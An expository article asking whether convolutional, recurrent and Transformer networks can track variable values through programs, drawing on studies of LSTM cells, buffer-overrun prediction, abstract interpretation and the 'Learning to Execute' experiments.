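# Can neural sequence models track data values through a program, or do they learn only its syntax?

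## Syntax, values and the networks in question

Since about 2014, researchers have trained neural networks on large amounts of source code, the text of computer programs, to complete code, correct it and find faults in it. These networks became good at producing text that looks like a program, but this does not show that they work out what the program does, in particular which values its variables hold while it runs.

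A program of three lines, here in the language Python, is enough to show the difference:

```
x = 3
y = x + 4
print(10 / (y - 7))
```

A variable is a name that stands for a value, and an assignment is a line that gives a variable its value, as line one gives x the value 3. Python's syntax, or grammar, determines whether a text is a valid program. An assignment needs a name to the left of the equals sign and an expression to the right, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. Without its last bracket, Python would reject the program before running any of it. The program above is syntactically valid, but it crashes because line two makes y equal to 7, so line three divides ten by zero. Changing the 3 to a 5 leaves the syntax the same, but the program then prints 5.0.

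A program's semantics is what the program does when it runs. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) points out that the result of execution defines a program's semantics precisely. This makes code convenient for studying whether a network has grasped meaning, because English sentences have no comparable standard to check against.

The program state is the set of values that all the variables hold at one moment. After line one it is x = 3, and after line two it is x = 3, y = 7. Value tracking means working out the program state from the text. Data flow is the route a value takes from the line that sets it to the lines that use it. Here, the 3 passes from line one to line two, which computes the 7 used in line three. In longer programs the route is harder to see, because the order of the text is not the order of execution. Wang, Singh and Su (2017), in *Dynamic Neural Program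 Embeddings for Program Repair*, give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. For the list 1, 5, 3, the line that updates the running maximum appears once in the text but executes for the 1 and the 5, and not for the 3.

### Four pieces of machinery

Networks compute with numbers, so they first convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A token is the smallest unit of text that a model reads, such as a name, a symbol or a number (in some models, a single character). The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with similar roles tend to have similar embeddings. At the start, nothing in the embeddings indicates that 70 is larger than 53, and the network can learn this only from the training examples.

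A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters to every short window of the text. A filter responds strongly where the window matches a pattern it has learned, such as an equals sign where a comparison should be. Many CNN text classifiers then keep only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the text it occurred. This works fairly well for detecting local phrases, but poorly for detecting that one assignment to x came after another, unless both fall within the same window or further layers combine the windows.

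A recurrent network, or RNN, reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers, at each one. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses the word "hello" to explain why the hidden state is needed. After the first l the correct next letter is l, and after the second it is o, so the network needs information from earlier letters to predict the next one. But the hidden state must hold everything the network retains about line one of a program while it reads the lines that follow. The best-known recurrent network, the LSTM, adds memory cells with gates, which are learned switches that control when a cell takes in new content, when it clears the old, and when its content affects the output.

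Attention is a weighted look-up. The network keeps the earlier items themselves, forms a query from the current item, scores each stored item by how well it matches the query, and averages their contents according to the scores. Karpathy compares it to a pointer in the language C that points to every address in memory at once, at some more strongly than at others. In the three-line program, the y on line three would serve as the query, and line two should score highest. But line two contains "x + 4" rather than 7, so one look-up is not enough to find the value of y. Memory networks attend over the stored lines of their input. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, attend over tokens in every layer.

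### What networks had learned from code by 2017

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) provides the best evidence from the period on what a recurrent network learns from code. It trained LSTMs to predict the next character of the Linux kernel's source, a file of 6.2 million characters, trained others in the same way on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, and then examined their individual cells. Some cells tracked recognizable features of the text. In the networks trained on code, some switched on inside comments and strings, or grew stronger as the indentation deepened. In those trained on the novel, one cell started high at the beginning of a line and decayed with each character until the next line break, in effect measuring line length, and another switched on inside quotation marks. The error signal in training reached back only 100 characters, yet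 the quotation cell kept its state over a passage of about 230.

They also studied how well the LSTM predicts the closing brace, which in C ends a block of code that may have opened hundreds of characters earlier. They compared the LSTM with a model that predicts from only the last 20 characters. When the opening and closing braces were within 20 characters of each other, the LSTM did only slightly better. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

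To place a brace well, a network must track how many blocks are open and roughly where in the layout it is. It does not need the value of any variable, since the brace that closes a loop belongs in the same place whether the loop runs four times or never. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for inspecting hidden states, isolates this skill with an artificial language of brackets and digits nested up to four deep. Several hidden states of an LSTM trained on this language appeared to follow the nesting level. Nesting level is a quantity that a network carries forward and updates, so recurrent networks of the time did track something. Tracking variables is different because the result of "y = x + 4" depends on what x holds, while an opening bracket always adds one to the depth.

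In Karpathy's own larger-scale experiments, networks of about ten million parameters trained on 474 megabytes of C generated code with tidy indentation, matching brackets and very few syntax errors. The common fault was that the network "can't keep track of variable names": it used variables it had never declared, declared others it never used, and in one function compared a variable with itself. Tracking names is easier than tracking values, because it only requires remembering that a name has occurred, not what it currently stands for.

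Two projects applied this kind of learning to student homework. In *Automated Correction for Syntax Errors in Programming Assignments using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bhatia and Singh (2016) trained a separate network for each of five exercises in an online Python course, using every submission that parsed, whether or not it was a correct solution. Their system fed the network the text of a faulty program up to the error, then tried inserting the tokens the network predicted next or substituting them for the faulty ones. If that failed, it replaced the whole line. It accepted the first version that parsed. The system completely repaired 31.69 percent of 14,203 faulty submissions, and the rate for individual exercises ranged from 18 to 60 percent.

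A suggestion counted as successful if it passed the parser. One student, writing a recursive power function that should reduce the exponent by one at each call, had typed "exp=1" instead of "exp-1". The system's top suggestion was "exp-11", which parses but computes the wrong result. The data preparation made tracking values even harder. It replaced rare tokens, many of them variable names, with one generic label, and a network that reads two variables as the same token is unlikely to keep their values apart.

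The other project, *sk_p* (Pu, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2016), is harder to classify. Later papers have cited it as a corrector of syntax errors, but on average only 18 percent of its successful corrections were of that kind. The rest fixed programs that ran but gave wrong answers, which looks like a semantic task. The network saw one statement before a gap and one after it, and proposed likely statements to fill it. The system combined these proposals into up to 5,000 whole programs and ran each against the course's test suite until one passed. In one example, that was the 337th program tried. So only the Python interpreter computed with values. Replacing the network with a plain dictionary of memorised three-statement fragments even improved the results, correcting 35 percent of the submissions on average against the network's 29.

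### The claim of 2017 and the word "cannot"

In *End-to-End Prediction of Buffer Overruns from Raw Source Code*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2017) wrote that convolutional and recurrent networks may learn patterns and structures in code, but "they cannot keep track of how values are changed". They made this claim in the introduction, before presenting any experiment, as the reason for trying a memory network instead. Just before it, they made the milder claim that deep networks had shown "less success" at understanding how values move through code.

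"Cannot" is a strong word, and it could mean at least three things here.

The claim that a network cannot track data values could mean that its architecture is unable to represent the computation, whatever the weights. Theorists call this a question of expressivity. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) explains that such results concern whether suitable weights exist, and leave open whether training would find them. The standard is usually strict. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), an architecture solves a problem only if a single model gives the correct output for every input, however long. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes limits for both recurrent networks and Transformers. A recurrent state of fixed size can hold only so much for later recall, while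 a Transformer of fixed depth has difficulty with long chains of updates that must happen in order. These limits do not prevent either architecture from handling a three-line program.

Or it could mean that suitable weights exist but training fails to find them. Karpathy and colleagues noted that anyone can write down by hand the weights of a cell that detects quotation marks, but it took an experiment to show that ordinary training discovers such a cell. They also found that when the LSTM trained on *War and Peace* failed to predict the letters of a name like "Mary" at its first appearance, it nearly always failed in the same way at the second, although the name was in the text it had just read. The network could in principle have stored the name, but it had not learned to. Recovering something from earlier in the text is a large part of value tracking.

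The remaining possibility is that the training task never required the network to track values. A network trained to predict the next character, or to produce lines that parse, loses little accuracy by ignoring a variable's value. In that case, changing the task would solve the problem without a change to the architecture. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) tests a stronger hypothesis, that training on text alone never leads a model to represent a program's semantics. It reports evidence against this hypothesis from a language model trained on programs together with examples of their inputs and outputs.

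Choi and colleagues' sentence is most naturally read as a claim about architecture. The earlier work on syntax is weak evidence for that claim, because nobody had required the Linux models or the homework correctors to produce a value. There was also evidence against it. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) had already trained an LSTM to predict the output of short programs. Later in 2017, Wang and colleagues showed that recurrent networks could make good use of values they were given. Networks that read a recorded list of program states classified students' mistakes significantly better than networks that read the code as tokens or as a syntax tree. But an interpreter had computed those values, and it remained to be shown that networks could do the harder part, which was to get the values from the program's text.

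### Programs that differ in one value

A test of whether a network tracks values must be impossible to pass by knowing only the form of programs. The basic tool is the minimal pair, two programs that have the same form but behave differently because a single value differs. The three-line programs with x = 3 and x = 5 are such a pair. Only one of them crashes, and the brackets and layout don't show which.

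A network that ignores the value gives both members of a pair the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. If only pairs with both answers right earn credit, that network scores zero, and one that guesses randomly between two answers scores 25 percent. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) applies a similar rule to code generation. A model writes one program from tests that require, for example, the lower middle value of an even-length list, and another from tests that require the upper one. It earns credit only if each program follows its own tests.

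The same idea works if the rules change and the numbers stay the same. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) includes a version of a small language in which the grammar is unchanged but plus means minus, and multiplication and division are swapped. Under those rules, the crashing program at the top of this section would print 60. The programs in a pair can also differ in structure, but whoever makes the pair should run both programs. One prompt in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), a benchmark of edits that do or do not preserve behaviour, presents a rewritten "if" statement as equivalent to the original, but the rewrite prints B where the original prints A.

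One pair proves little, because a network can memorise that programs containing "x = 3" crash. Varying the other lines makes this shortcut fail. If the second line is "y = x + 2", for example, x = 5 causes the crash and x = 3 is harmless. It also helps to add an unused variable, such as "z = 8", and change its value instead. This changes the program's state but not the data flow into the last line, so a network that changes its prediction is reacting to the digit rather than to where the value goes.

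## Why run-time errors depend on values

A run-time error is a fault that appears only when a grammatically correct program runs, such as the division by zero in the three-line Python program. Choi and colleagues focused their experiments on another example, the buffer overrun, a write past the end of a block of memory. C programs are prone to buffer overruns because C does not check whether a write stays within the block.

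Their introductory example, here with shorter names and only the lines that matter, looks like this:

```
int i = 70;
char buf[53];
buf[i] = 'H';
```

Line one stores 70 in the variable i. Line two reserves buf, an array of 53 numbered cells that each hold one character. Line three writes the letter H into the cell whose number, or index, is the value of i. To judge line three, a reader has to compare the value of i, set in line one, with the length of buf, set in line two. Here the write falls outside the array because 70 is greater than 53. Changing one token in line one, from 70 to 50, would make the write harmless, even though line three would stay the same.

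C numbers array cells from 0, so an array of length n has cells 0 to n−1, and the last safe index for buf is 52. Papers sometimes word this rule loosely. Choi and colleagues describe an alarm when the index "exceeds" the length. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos, 2018) at one point defines a safe index as less than or equal to the length, though elsewhere it correctly treats an index equal to the length as unsafe. Taken literally, either wording would allow a write to buf[53], one cell past the end of the array.

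Programmers make the same mistake. CMU SEI's *ARR30-C. Do not form or use out-of-bounds pointers or array subscripts*, a rule from a C coding standard, includes a function that enlarges a table only when the requested position is greater than the table's size. When the position equals the size, the table isn't enlarged and the function writes just past its end. Another function in the rule checks the index against the upper limit but doesn't check whether it is negative.

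The C standard leaves the result of such a write undefined. The program may crash, or it may overwrite some other variable and keep running. In the worst case, an attacker can use the overrun to run their own code, as the Blaster worm did in 2003. The Windows code it exploited copied a computer's name into an array until it reached a backslash, without checking for the end of the array. CMU SEI cites an estimate that the worm caused at least $525 million in damage.

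### Adding complications

In the harder programs that Choi and colleagues generated, the length of the array sits in a variable, and that variable may change:

```
int n = 31;
n = 48;
char *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(char));
```

The function malloc reserves memory while the program runs. The line that creates buf no longer contains its length, so the reader has to find n and then its value. Two lines assign a value to n, and only their order shows that buf has 48 cells. Some of the generated programs instead change n after the call to malloc, which doesn't change the length of buf. The length depends on the value n had when malloc ran, so always using the first value of n in the text, or always the last, would sometimes give the wrong length.

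These programs have no branches or loops, and anyone with a pencil can work through them from top to bottom. Sestili and colleagues added both, along with values that nobody can know in advance. This program is adapted from theirs:

```
char buf[50];
int i = 42;
int limit = rand();
if (limit >= 9) {
    limit = 69;
}
while (i < limit) {
    i++;
}
buf[i] = 's';
```

The function rand returns an unpredictable whole number, zero or greater. If the number is below 9, the loop never runs, i is still 42 at the last line, and the write is safe. Otherwise limit becomes 69, the loop adds one to i 27 times, and the write goes out of bounds. A single bad case makes the program unsafe, so the reader has to check both cases, and ten independent branches in a row could produce 1,024. The loop is also hard to follow because no line assigns 69 to i, so the reader has to count up from 42 or reason that the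 loop cannot end before i reaches limit.

In the original program the array has 11 cells rather than 50, so 42 and 69 both lie outside it. Someone who only compares 42 with 11 gets the right answer without following the branch or the loop. Sestili and colleagues present this write as the harder of the program's two, but a correct verdict on it is poor evidence that a network followed the control flow.

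### How a static analyser follows values

A static analyser reasons about a program's behaviour without running it. It cannot try every number that rand might return, so it must treat many program states at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the standard theory for this, abstract interpretation, in 1977. The analyser executes the program on descriptions of states, and the description at each line must cover every state that could occur there.

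The simplest useful description of a number is an interval, which gives its lowest and highest possible values. Cousot (2024) recalls that the idea goes back to a summer school in 1973, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by thinking up facts that hold at each step. Radhia Cousot thought of calculating such facts instead, and started with intervals.

Pichardie and Jensen (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation*, set out the rules. Adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. A test trims an interval, so that after the test "i < 50" succeeds, the upper bound of i is at most 49. Where two routes through the program meet, the analyser joins their intervals into [min(a, c), max(b, d)]. A loop that fills an array shows these rules at work:

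```
char buf[50];
int i = 0;
while (i < 50) {
    buf[i] = 'x';
    i = i + 1;
}
```

| Stage | i at the top of the loop | i at the write | i after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Join with the first pass | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
| Widening | [0, ∞] | [0, 49] | [1, 50] |
| Narrowing | [0, 50] | [0, 49] | [1, 50] |

After the first pass, i returns to the top of the loop as 1, and joining it with the initial 0 gives [0, 1]. The next rounds would give [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on. The interval would stop growing after about fifty rounds here, but in other loops it may never stop. In *Static Program Analysis Part 5*, Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a counter that rises as long as input keeps arriving, so its upper bound never settles.

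The analyser therefore overestimates. When a bound keeps moving, it replaces that bound with infinity, a step called widening. The loop test then restricts [0, ∞] to [0, 49] at the write, and adding 1 gives [1, 50]. That lies within the interval already assumed at the top of the loop, so no new values can appear and the analyser can stop. One more round, called narrowing, lowers the infinite bound to 50. (Møller and Schwartzbach also describe a widening that jumps to the next constant in the program, which would find the 50 directly.) Every index from 0 to 49 is valid for an array of 50 cells, so the analyser has proved all fifty writes safe. If the array had 49 cells, it would correctly issue a warning. Pichardie and Jensen apply the same method to insertion sort, which has nested loops, and show that every access to an array of 100 elements stays in bounds.

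The method loses some precision. In the program with rand, the analyser finds that i lies in [42, 69] at the last line, although i can only be 42 or 69. This is harmless when checking whether i fits into buf. But if the last line divided 10 by i − 50, the analyser would warn of a division by zero that can never happen, because the interval includes 50. The manual of Frama-C, an analyser for C, describes such results as approximate but correct, because the actual value is among those proposed. It also describes an option to analyse the two sides of a branch separately. Here, that would leave exactly 42 and 69 and remove the false alarm, but the analyser would have more cases to work through.

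### Soundness, completeness and undecidability

Sestili and colleagues call an analysis sound if it never accepts a faulty program, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. A CMU SEI guideline swaps the two terms, which causes confusion. To resolve this, Smaragdakis suggests calling an analysis sound if everything it reports is true. Soundness then means no missed faults for a tool that certifies programs as safe, and no false alarms for a tool that reports faults.

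Having either property alone is easy. A tool that warns about every line misses nothing, and a tool that never warns raises no false alarms. No tool can have both for all programs, and the argument is short. Let S be any piece of code that touches no arrays, and put it in front of a bad write:

```
char buf[53];
S;
buf[53] = 'H';
```

The overrun happens if and only if S finishes. An analyser that always gave the right answer would therefore determine, for every S, whether S finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 to be undecidable, meaning that no program solves it in every case.

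Oh (2018), one of Choi's co-authors, gives a version that concerns values directly. One branch of a program sets x to 1, and the other runs some code S and then sets x to 2. Whether x can be 2 at the end depends on whether S finishes, so value tracking is undecidable in general. Rice's theorem of 1951 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Oh (2026), in *AAA616*, presents the theorem as a hard limit on program analysis.

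The limit applies to neural networks as much as to any other tool, but it lends little support to the claim that they "cannot" track values. As Talbot (2024) puts the theorem, an analyser cannot be general, automatic, sound and complete at once, but it can be the other three if it gives up generality. The programs of Choi and colleagues always finish and take no input, so a simple interpreter could give the right answer every time. If a network fails on them, this limit is not the cause.

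Developers of analysers for real code choose which kinds of mistake their tools may make. Frama-C's value analysis is designed to miss no faults. The Clang static analyser, according to Sestili and colleagues, uses shortcuts that can miss faults, such as following a loop for a limited number of passes. In the loop above, with an array of 49 cells, the overrun comes on the fiftieth pass, so a tool that stopped after ten passes would miss it.

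### Why these faults are hard to learn

A neural network must learn from labelled examples to tell safe programs from unsafe ones, without any built-in interval rules. Buffer overruns are hard to learn this way.

Run-time errors have no characteristic form in a program's text. A missing bracket is visible, but "buf[i] = 'H'" looks the same whether it is safe or not. The text can also contain misleading cues. Suppose a generator picks the buffer's length and the index independently and evenly from 1 to 100. A network that ignores the length and predicts "unsafe" whenever the index is above 50 will be right about three times in four. This accuracy looks like partial success even though the network never compares the index with the length, and training may converge on this rule.

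The evidence is also some distance from the fault. Choi and colleagues' programs average 16 lines and contain up to four dummy variables, which receive values in the same way as the relevant ones. In real code, the evidence is more spread out. In the code that Blaster exploited, one function declared the array and another overran it, so a reader can't tell the array's length from the loop alone.

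Faults are also rare in working software, since programmers fix the ones they notice. If one write in a thousand were faulty, a network that always answered "safe" would be 99.9 percent accurate but catch no faults. One that caught every fault but also raised an alarm on 5 percent of the safe writes would produce about fifty false alarms for each real one. Synthetic data hides this problem. In Sestili and colleagues' test programs, roughly 59 percent of the buffer writes are unsafe, and they sampled training examples so that each type of label appeared equally often.

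Labels are the hardest part to obtain. A parser finds a syntax error instantly, so Bhatia and Singh could check thousands of homework repairs automatically. Running a C program reveals a buffer overrun only if the chosen input triggers it, and even then the program may not crash. To label a write as safe, someone has to prove that no input makes it fail. Collections of labelled faults are therefore small. The Juliet Test Suite, a public set of C programs with planted faults, has 4,096 lines with buffer overruns, divided among 116 variants. When Sestili and colleagues trained memory networks on it, each network ended up giving every write the same label.

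Both groups dealt with the shortage by generating programs, because a generator that picks the numbers can also work out the correct label. But Sestili and colleagues found that none of Choi and colleagues' programs was valid C, so nobody could compile them unmodified to check the labels. Even in a valid program, the right label can depend on convention. A C program's behaviour is undefined after one overrun, so the language doesn't determine how to label a later bad write. Sestili and colleagues labelled each write as if the program had kept running normally after any earlier overrun. Some analysers instead treat the program as ending at the first overrun, so the team cut its test set from 76,549 writes to 51,468 to compare with them more fairly.

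## How convolutional and recurrent networks carry a value forward

Checking whether `buf[i] = 'H'` is in bounds requires comparing the index with the buffer's length. A CNN can combine the two only within its windows or in later processing of their outputs, while an LSTM has to carry them in a state that it updates at every token.

### Filters and pooling

The CNN that Choi and colleagues tried on buffer overruns follows a design by Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, who used it for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. It has a single layer of filters. If each token's embedding has k numbers and a filter covers h tokens, the filter w has h × k weights. It computes one number for each window of the text:

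```
c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h-1} + b)
```

Here x_{i:i+h-1} stands for the embeddings of tokens i to i+h−1, one after another. The dot multiplies each of their numbers by the matching weight and adds up the products, b is a learned constant, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. A text of n tokens gives n−h+1 such numbers, and max-pooling keeps only the largest:

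```
ĉ = max(c_1, c_2, ..., c_{n-h+1})
```

Kim used windows of three, four and five tokens, with 100 filters for each size. The network therefore reduces a text of any length to 300 numbers, and a last layer uses them to calculate the probability of each label.

A filter is sensitive to token order within its window because it has separate weights for each position. It can respond strongly to "i = 70" and weakly to "70 = i". So this CNN can connect a number with a variable as long as both fit within five tokens, as they do in `int i = 70;`.

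In C they often don't fit. These two programs reserve memory in the same way as many of Choi and colleagues' generated ones:

```
a = (char*)malloc(70*sizeof(char));
b = (char*)malloc(53*sizeof(char));
a[60] = 'H';
```

```
a = (char*)malloc(53*sizeof(char));
b = (char*)malloc(70*sizeof(char));
a[60] = 'H';
```

The write is safe in the upper program, where a has 70 cells, and out of bounds in the lower one, where a has 53. If every bracket and symbol counts as a token, a window must be nine tokens wide to contain both the name a and the number in its line, or that number and the name at the start of the next line. This CNN's windows span at most five tokens, so the two programs consist of exactly the same windows in a different order. Every filter therefore has the same maximum for both programs, and the last layer receives the same 300 numbers. Training cannot make this CNN give the programs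 different labels, so it will always be wrong about one of them.

Wider filters would solve this pair, but max-pooling also discards information that a window did contain. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) points out that the last layer receives only the maximum scores, not the tokens that produced them. Suppose a filter responds to assignments, and responds more strongly to larger numbers. If i is 70 and some unused variable is 90, pooling keeps the response to the 90 and discards the response to the 70. A filter that responds only to assignments to i avoids this, but if the program sets i to 70 and many lines later to 50, pooling still keeps the response to the 70, even though value tracking usually needs the latest assignment.

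One way round this is to keep each filter's k highest responses in their original order, instead of only the highest, as *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) does. With k = 2, a filter that responds to the number after "malloc(" would give its higher response first for the upper program and second for the lower program. This method still loses the responses' exact positions.

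Adding convolutional layers before the pooling also helps. The filters of a second layer read the outputs of the first, so they cover a longer stretch of text. With windows of three, each extra layer adds two tokens, and four layers reach the nine tokens that the malloc line needs. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, used dilated filters, which skip tokens, and doubled the spacing from layer to layer. Three dilated layers with windows of three reach 15 tokens, and eight reach 511. In one test, a network had to reproduce ten digits after a long run of blanks. The deep CNN succeeded at every length tested, while the LSTM's accuracy fell to chance as the run grew.

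A stack of convolutional layers has a reach fixed by its design and cannot use a value that lies further back. But convolution does not in general discard position. Choi and colleagues' statement that in CNNs "any positional information is discarded" is true of the shallow classifier they tested, which pools over the whole text.

### One assignment inside an LSTM

An LSTM has no window. At each token t it computes:

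```
f_t = σ(W_f [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g)    new content
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t         memory cells
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                   hidden state
```

The inputs are the embedding x_t of the current token and the hidden state h_{t-1} from the previous token. The weights W and constants b are learned in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and the asterisk means multiplication element by element.

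The fifth line is the one that carries values forward. Take the program `n = 7; m = 4; print(n)` and a single cell reserved for n, which stores 7 as 0.7. With ideal gates, this happens:

| Token | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Cell afterwards | Output gate | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, after "n =" | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| each token of "m = 4" | 1 | 0 | anything | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
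| n, inside "print" | 1 | 0 | anything | 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 |

When the network reads the 7, other cells in the hidden state must already indicate that the previous tokens were "n =", so that this cell's gates can react to the 7 and ignore the 4. The final hidden state is tanh(0.7), or about 0.60. Because tanh never maps two inputs to the same output, later layers can recover the 7. A new assignment such as `n = 2` would set the forget gate to 0 again and replace the old content.

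Choi and colleagues objected that an LSTM's memory changes as it reads more text and so fails to preserve what came early. But the LSTM equations allow a cell to keep its content for any number of tokens, provided its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0.

Real gates, however, only come close to 0 and 1, and the small gaps compound. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves 37 percent of the content after 100 tokens, and one of 0.9 leaves less than half after seven. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that LSTMs needed gate values near 0 and 1 to solve a copying task. But σ is almost flat there, so training hardly changes a gate that has reached such a value. In one experiment, the task was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 500, and the forget gates started at about 0.998. The standard LSTM had made no progress after 10,000 training steps, while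 a version with an additional gate, designed to make extreme values easier to adjust, solved the task.

### Why a fixed-size state fills up

One cell per variable is a simplification, since trained networks usually spread a number over many cells. Either way, the number of cells does not grow with the length of the program. The LSTM reads from left to right and cannot go back, so when it reads an assignment it has to store the value in case a later line uses it. Once every cell is helping to store values that may still be needed, adding another value must displace or blur an old one.

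In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) measured how much recurrent networks can store by giving them a list of random numbers to reproduce some steps later. They tuned each type of network very thoroughly, and all the common types stored roughly one number per hidden unit. By that measure, a layer of 400 cells could easily hold the values of a program with ten variables, but not those of a file with thousands.

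They also concluded that, contrary to common belief, this capacity is rarely what limits recurrent networks in practice, and that most differences between architectures came from how easily they trained. If that is right, an LSTM that loses track of a value in one of Choi and colleagues' short programs probably does so because training didn't find suitable gates, not because the network lacks capacity.

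### Learning to Execute

The earliest substantial evidence on whether training does find them comes from Zaremba and Sutskever, whose LSTM had to read a program and write down what it prints. They chose the programs to suit the architecture. Each could be evaluated in one pass from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory and in time proportional to its length. One of their examples has this form, here with other names and numbers:

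```
k=2150
for x in range(6):
    k+=340
m=(k+1200)
print((m+4815))
```

The correct output is 10205. The programs used Python syntax and combined addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignments, if-statements and loops, but no loops within loops. They took no input and ended by printing a single whole number. Two settings controlled the difficulty. Length was the number of digits in the program's numbers, and nesting was the number of times the generator combined one operation with another. Multiplying two long numbers takes more steps than a single pass allows, so the generator kept one factor in each multiplication, and the number of iterations of each loop, at or below four times the length setting.

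The LSTM received the text one character at a time and produced the answer the same way. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that replacing every character with an arbitrary other one would make the task no harder for the network, although the result would look like gibberish to a person.

The network had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million weights. Training it directly on hard programs worked poorly, so they compared four ways of choosing the examples:

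- The baseline used only programs of the full target difficulty.
- The naive curriculum started with one-digit numbers and a single operation, added digits whenever progress stalled, and then increased the nesting.
- The mixed strategy drew a random length and a random nesting, up to the target, for every program.
- The combined strategy took some examples from the naive curriculum and the rest from the mixed strategy.

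The combined strategy beat the baseline at every difficulty. The naive curriculum, which resembles how schools teach arithmetic, sometimes did worse than no curriculum at all. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the cause is the network's fixed-size state. While the network trains on five-digit numbers, it has no incentive to leave cells free, so it spreads the five digits over the whole state. It then has to rearrange everything to fit a sixth digit. Including a few hard examples from the start would prevent this. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't examine the state to check it.

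Results on a separate memorisation task are consistent with storage being a difficulty. The LSTM had to repeat sequences of 5 to 65 digits. Showing it the digits twice improved the results, even though the repetition added no information, and showing them twice in reverse order worked best.

Accuracy on programs fell as numbers got longer and nesting got deeper. The combined strategy reached 99 percent accuracy on plain addition of two 9-digit numbers.

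### What the accuracy figures measure

These accuracies are per character, not per whole answer. They were also measured with teacher forcing, which means that before predicting each character, the LSTM received the correct earlier characters of the answer, even where it had predicted something else. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledge that the accuracies would almost surely be lower if the network had to continue from its own output.

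One of their printed examples shows what such a result looks like:

```
e=1079
for x in range(10): e+=4729
print(e)
```

The correct output is 48369, and the LSTM trained with the combined strategy predicted 48009, an error of less than one percent. The leading 48 follows from a rough estimate, since ten times 4,700 plus 1,000 is 48,000. The final 9 is also easy to get, because adding the same whole number ten times adds a total that ends in zero, so the result ends in the same digit as 1079. Only the middle digits, 3 and 6, require the full calculation, and the network predicted zeros for both. It made a similar error on 8 × 786463, predicting 6270004 instead of 6291704.

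Because of teacher forcing, the network didn't produce 48009 entirely on its own. It received the correct 3 after its first wrong zero and the correct 6 after its second. Without that help, its final digit might have been different.

The paper's appendix prints sixty programs with predictions, ten for each of six difficulty settings. In 14 of them, the correct output already appears in the program, so the network only has to select and copy it. The LSTM trained with the combined strategy got 13 of these exactly right. In the other 46, it had to calculate the output, and it got 4 right. Sixty programs are a small sample, but the gap is wide. The LSTM could carry a number to the end of a program quite reliably but was much worse at changing it correctly along the way.

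One of the four successes is the kind of case the 2017 claim rules out. The program set i to 6404 and printed i + 8074, and the LSTM correctly answered 14478. When the same form of program used six-digit numbers, the LSTM got the first four digits right and then made an error.

Zaremba and Sutskever also wrote that they did not know "how heavily our model relies on memorization". Imperfect predictions can come from shortcuts. A network could add digit by digit and ignore carries, or it could memorise the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers and add longer numbers in pieces. Their network had room for a table of these sums, which has 10,000 entries of under 8 bits each, or at most 80,000 bits. Collins and colleagues' estimate of about 5 bits per weight would give the network a capacity of more than 12 million bits.

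The 99 percent accuracy on addition is hard to explain by these shortcuts alone. There are about 10^18 pairs of numbers with up to nine digits, far too many to memorise. In sums of long random numbers, a carry enters nearly half of the positions, so a network that ignored carries would get only about half of the digits right. Teacher forcing doesn't reveal the missing carry either, except where the two digits in a position add up to 9. The LSTM must therefore have learned something about carries. These results don't show whether it learned a general procedure, because the test programs, though new, came from the same generator with the same settings. Zaremba and Sutskever said that a test on clearly different programs would show this, but left it for later.

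### Later runs without the correct digits

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, repeated the tasks without supplying any correct digits at test time. They also counted how often the whole answer was right. Their own network, the Universal Transformer, applies one attention layer to all tokens again and again, where an ordinary Transformer has a fixed stack of different layers. The control task consists mainly of nested if-expressions. With numbers of up to five digits and nesting of up to two, the results were as follows, in percent of characters and percent of whole answers:

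| Network | Addition | Control | Full programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83 / 11 | 68 / 21 | 53 / 12 |
| Transformer | 100 / 100 | 93 / 66 | 71 / 29 |
| Universal Transformer | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89 / 63 |

The LSTM scored 83 percent on addition, but only 11 percent of its sums were entirely correct. On full programs, it gave the correct output about one time in eight. The ordinary Transformer did better on every task but also failed on most full programs.

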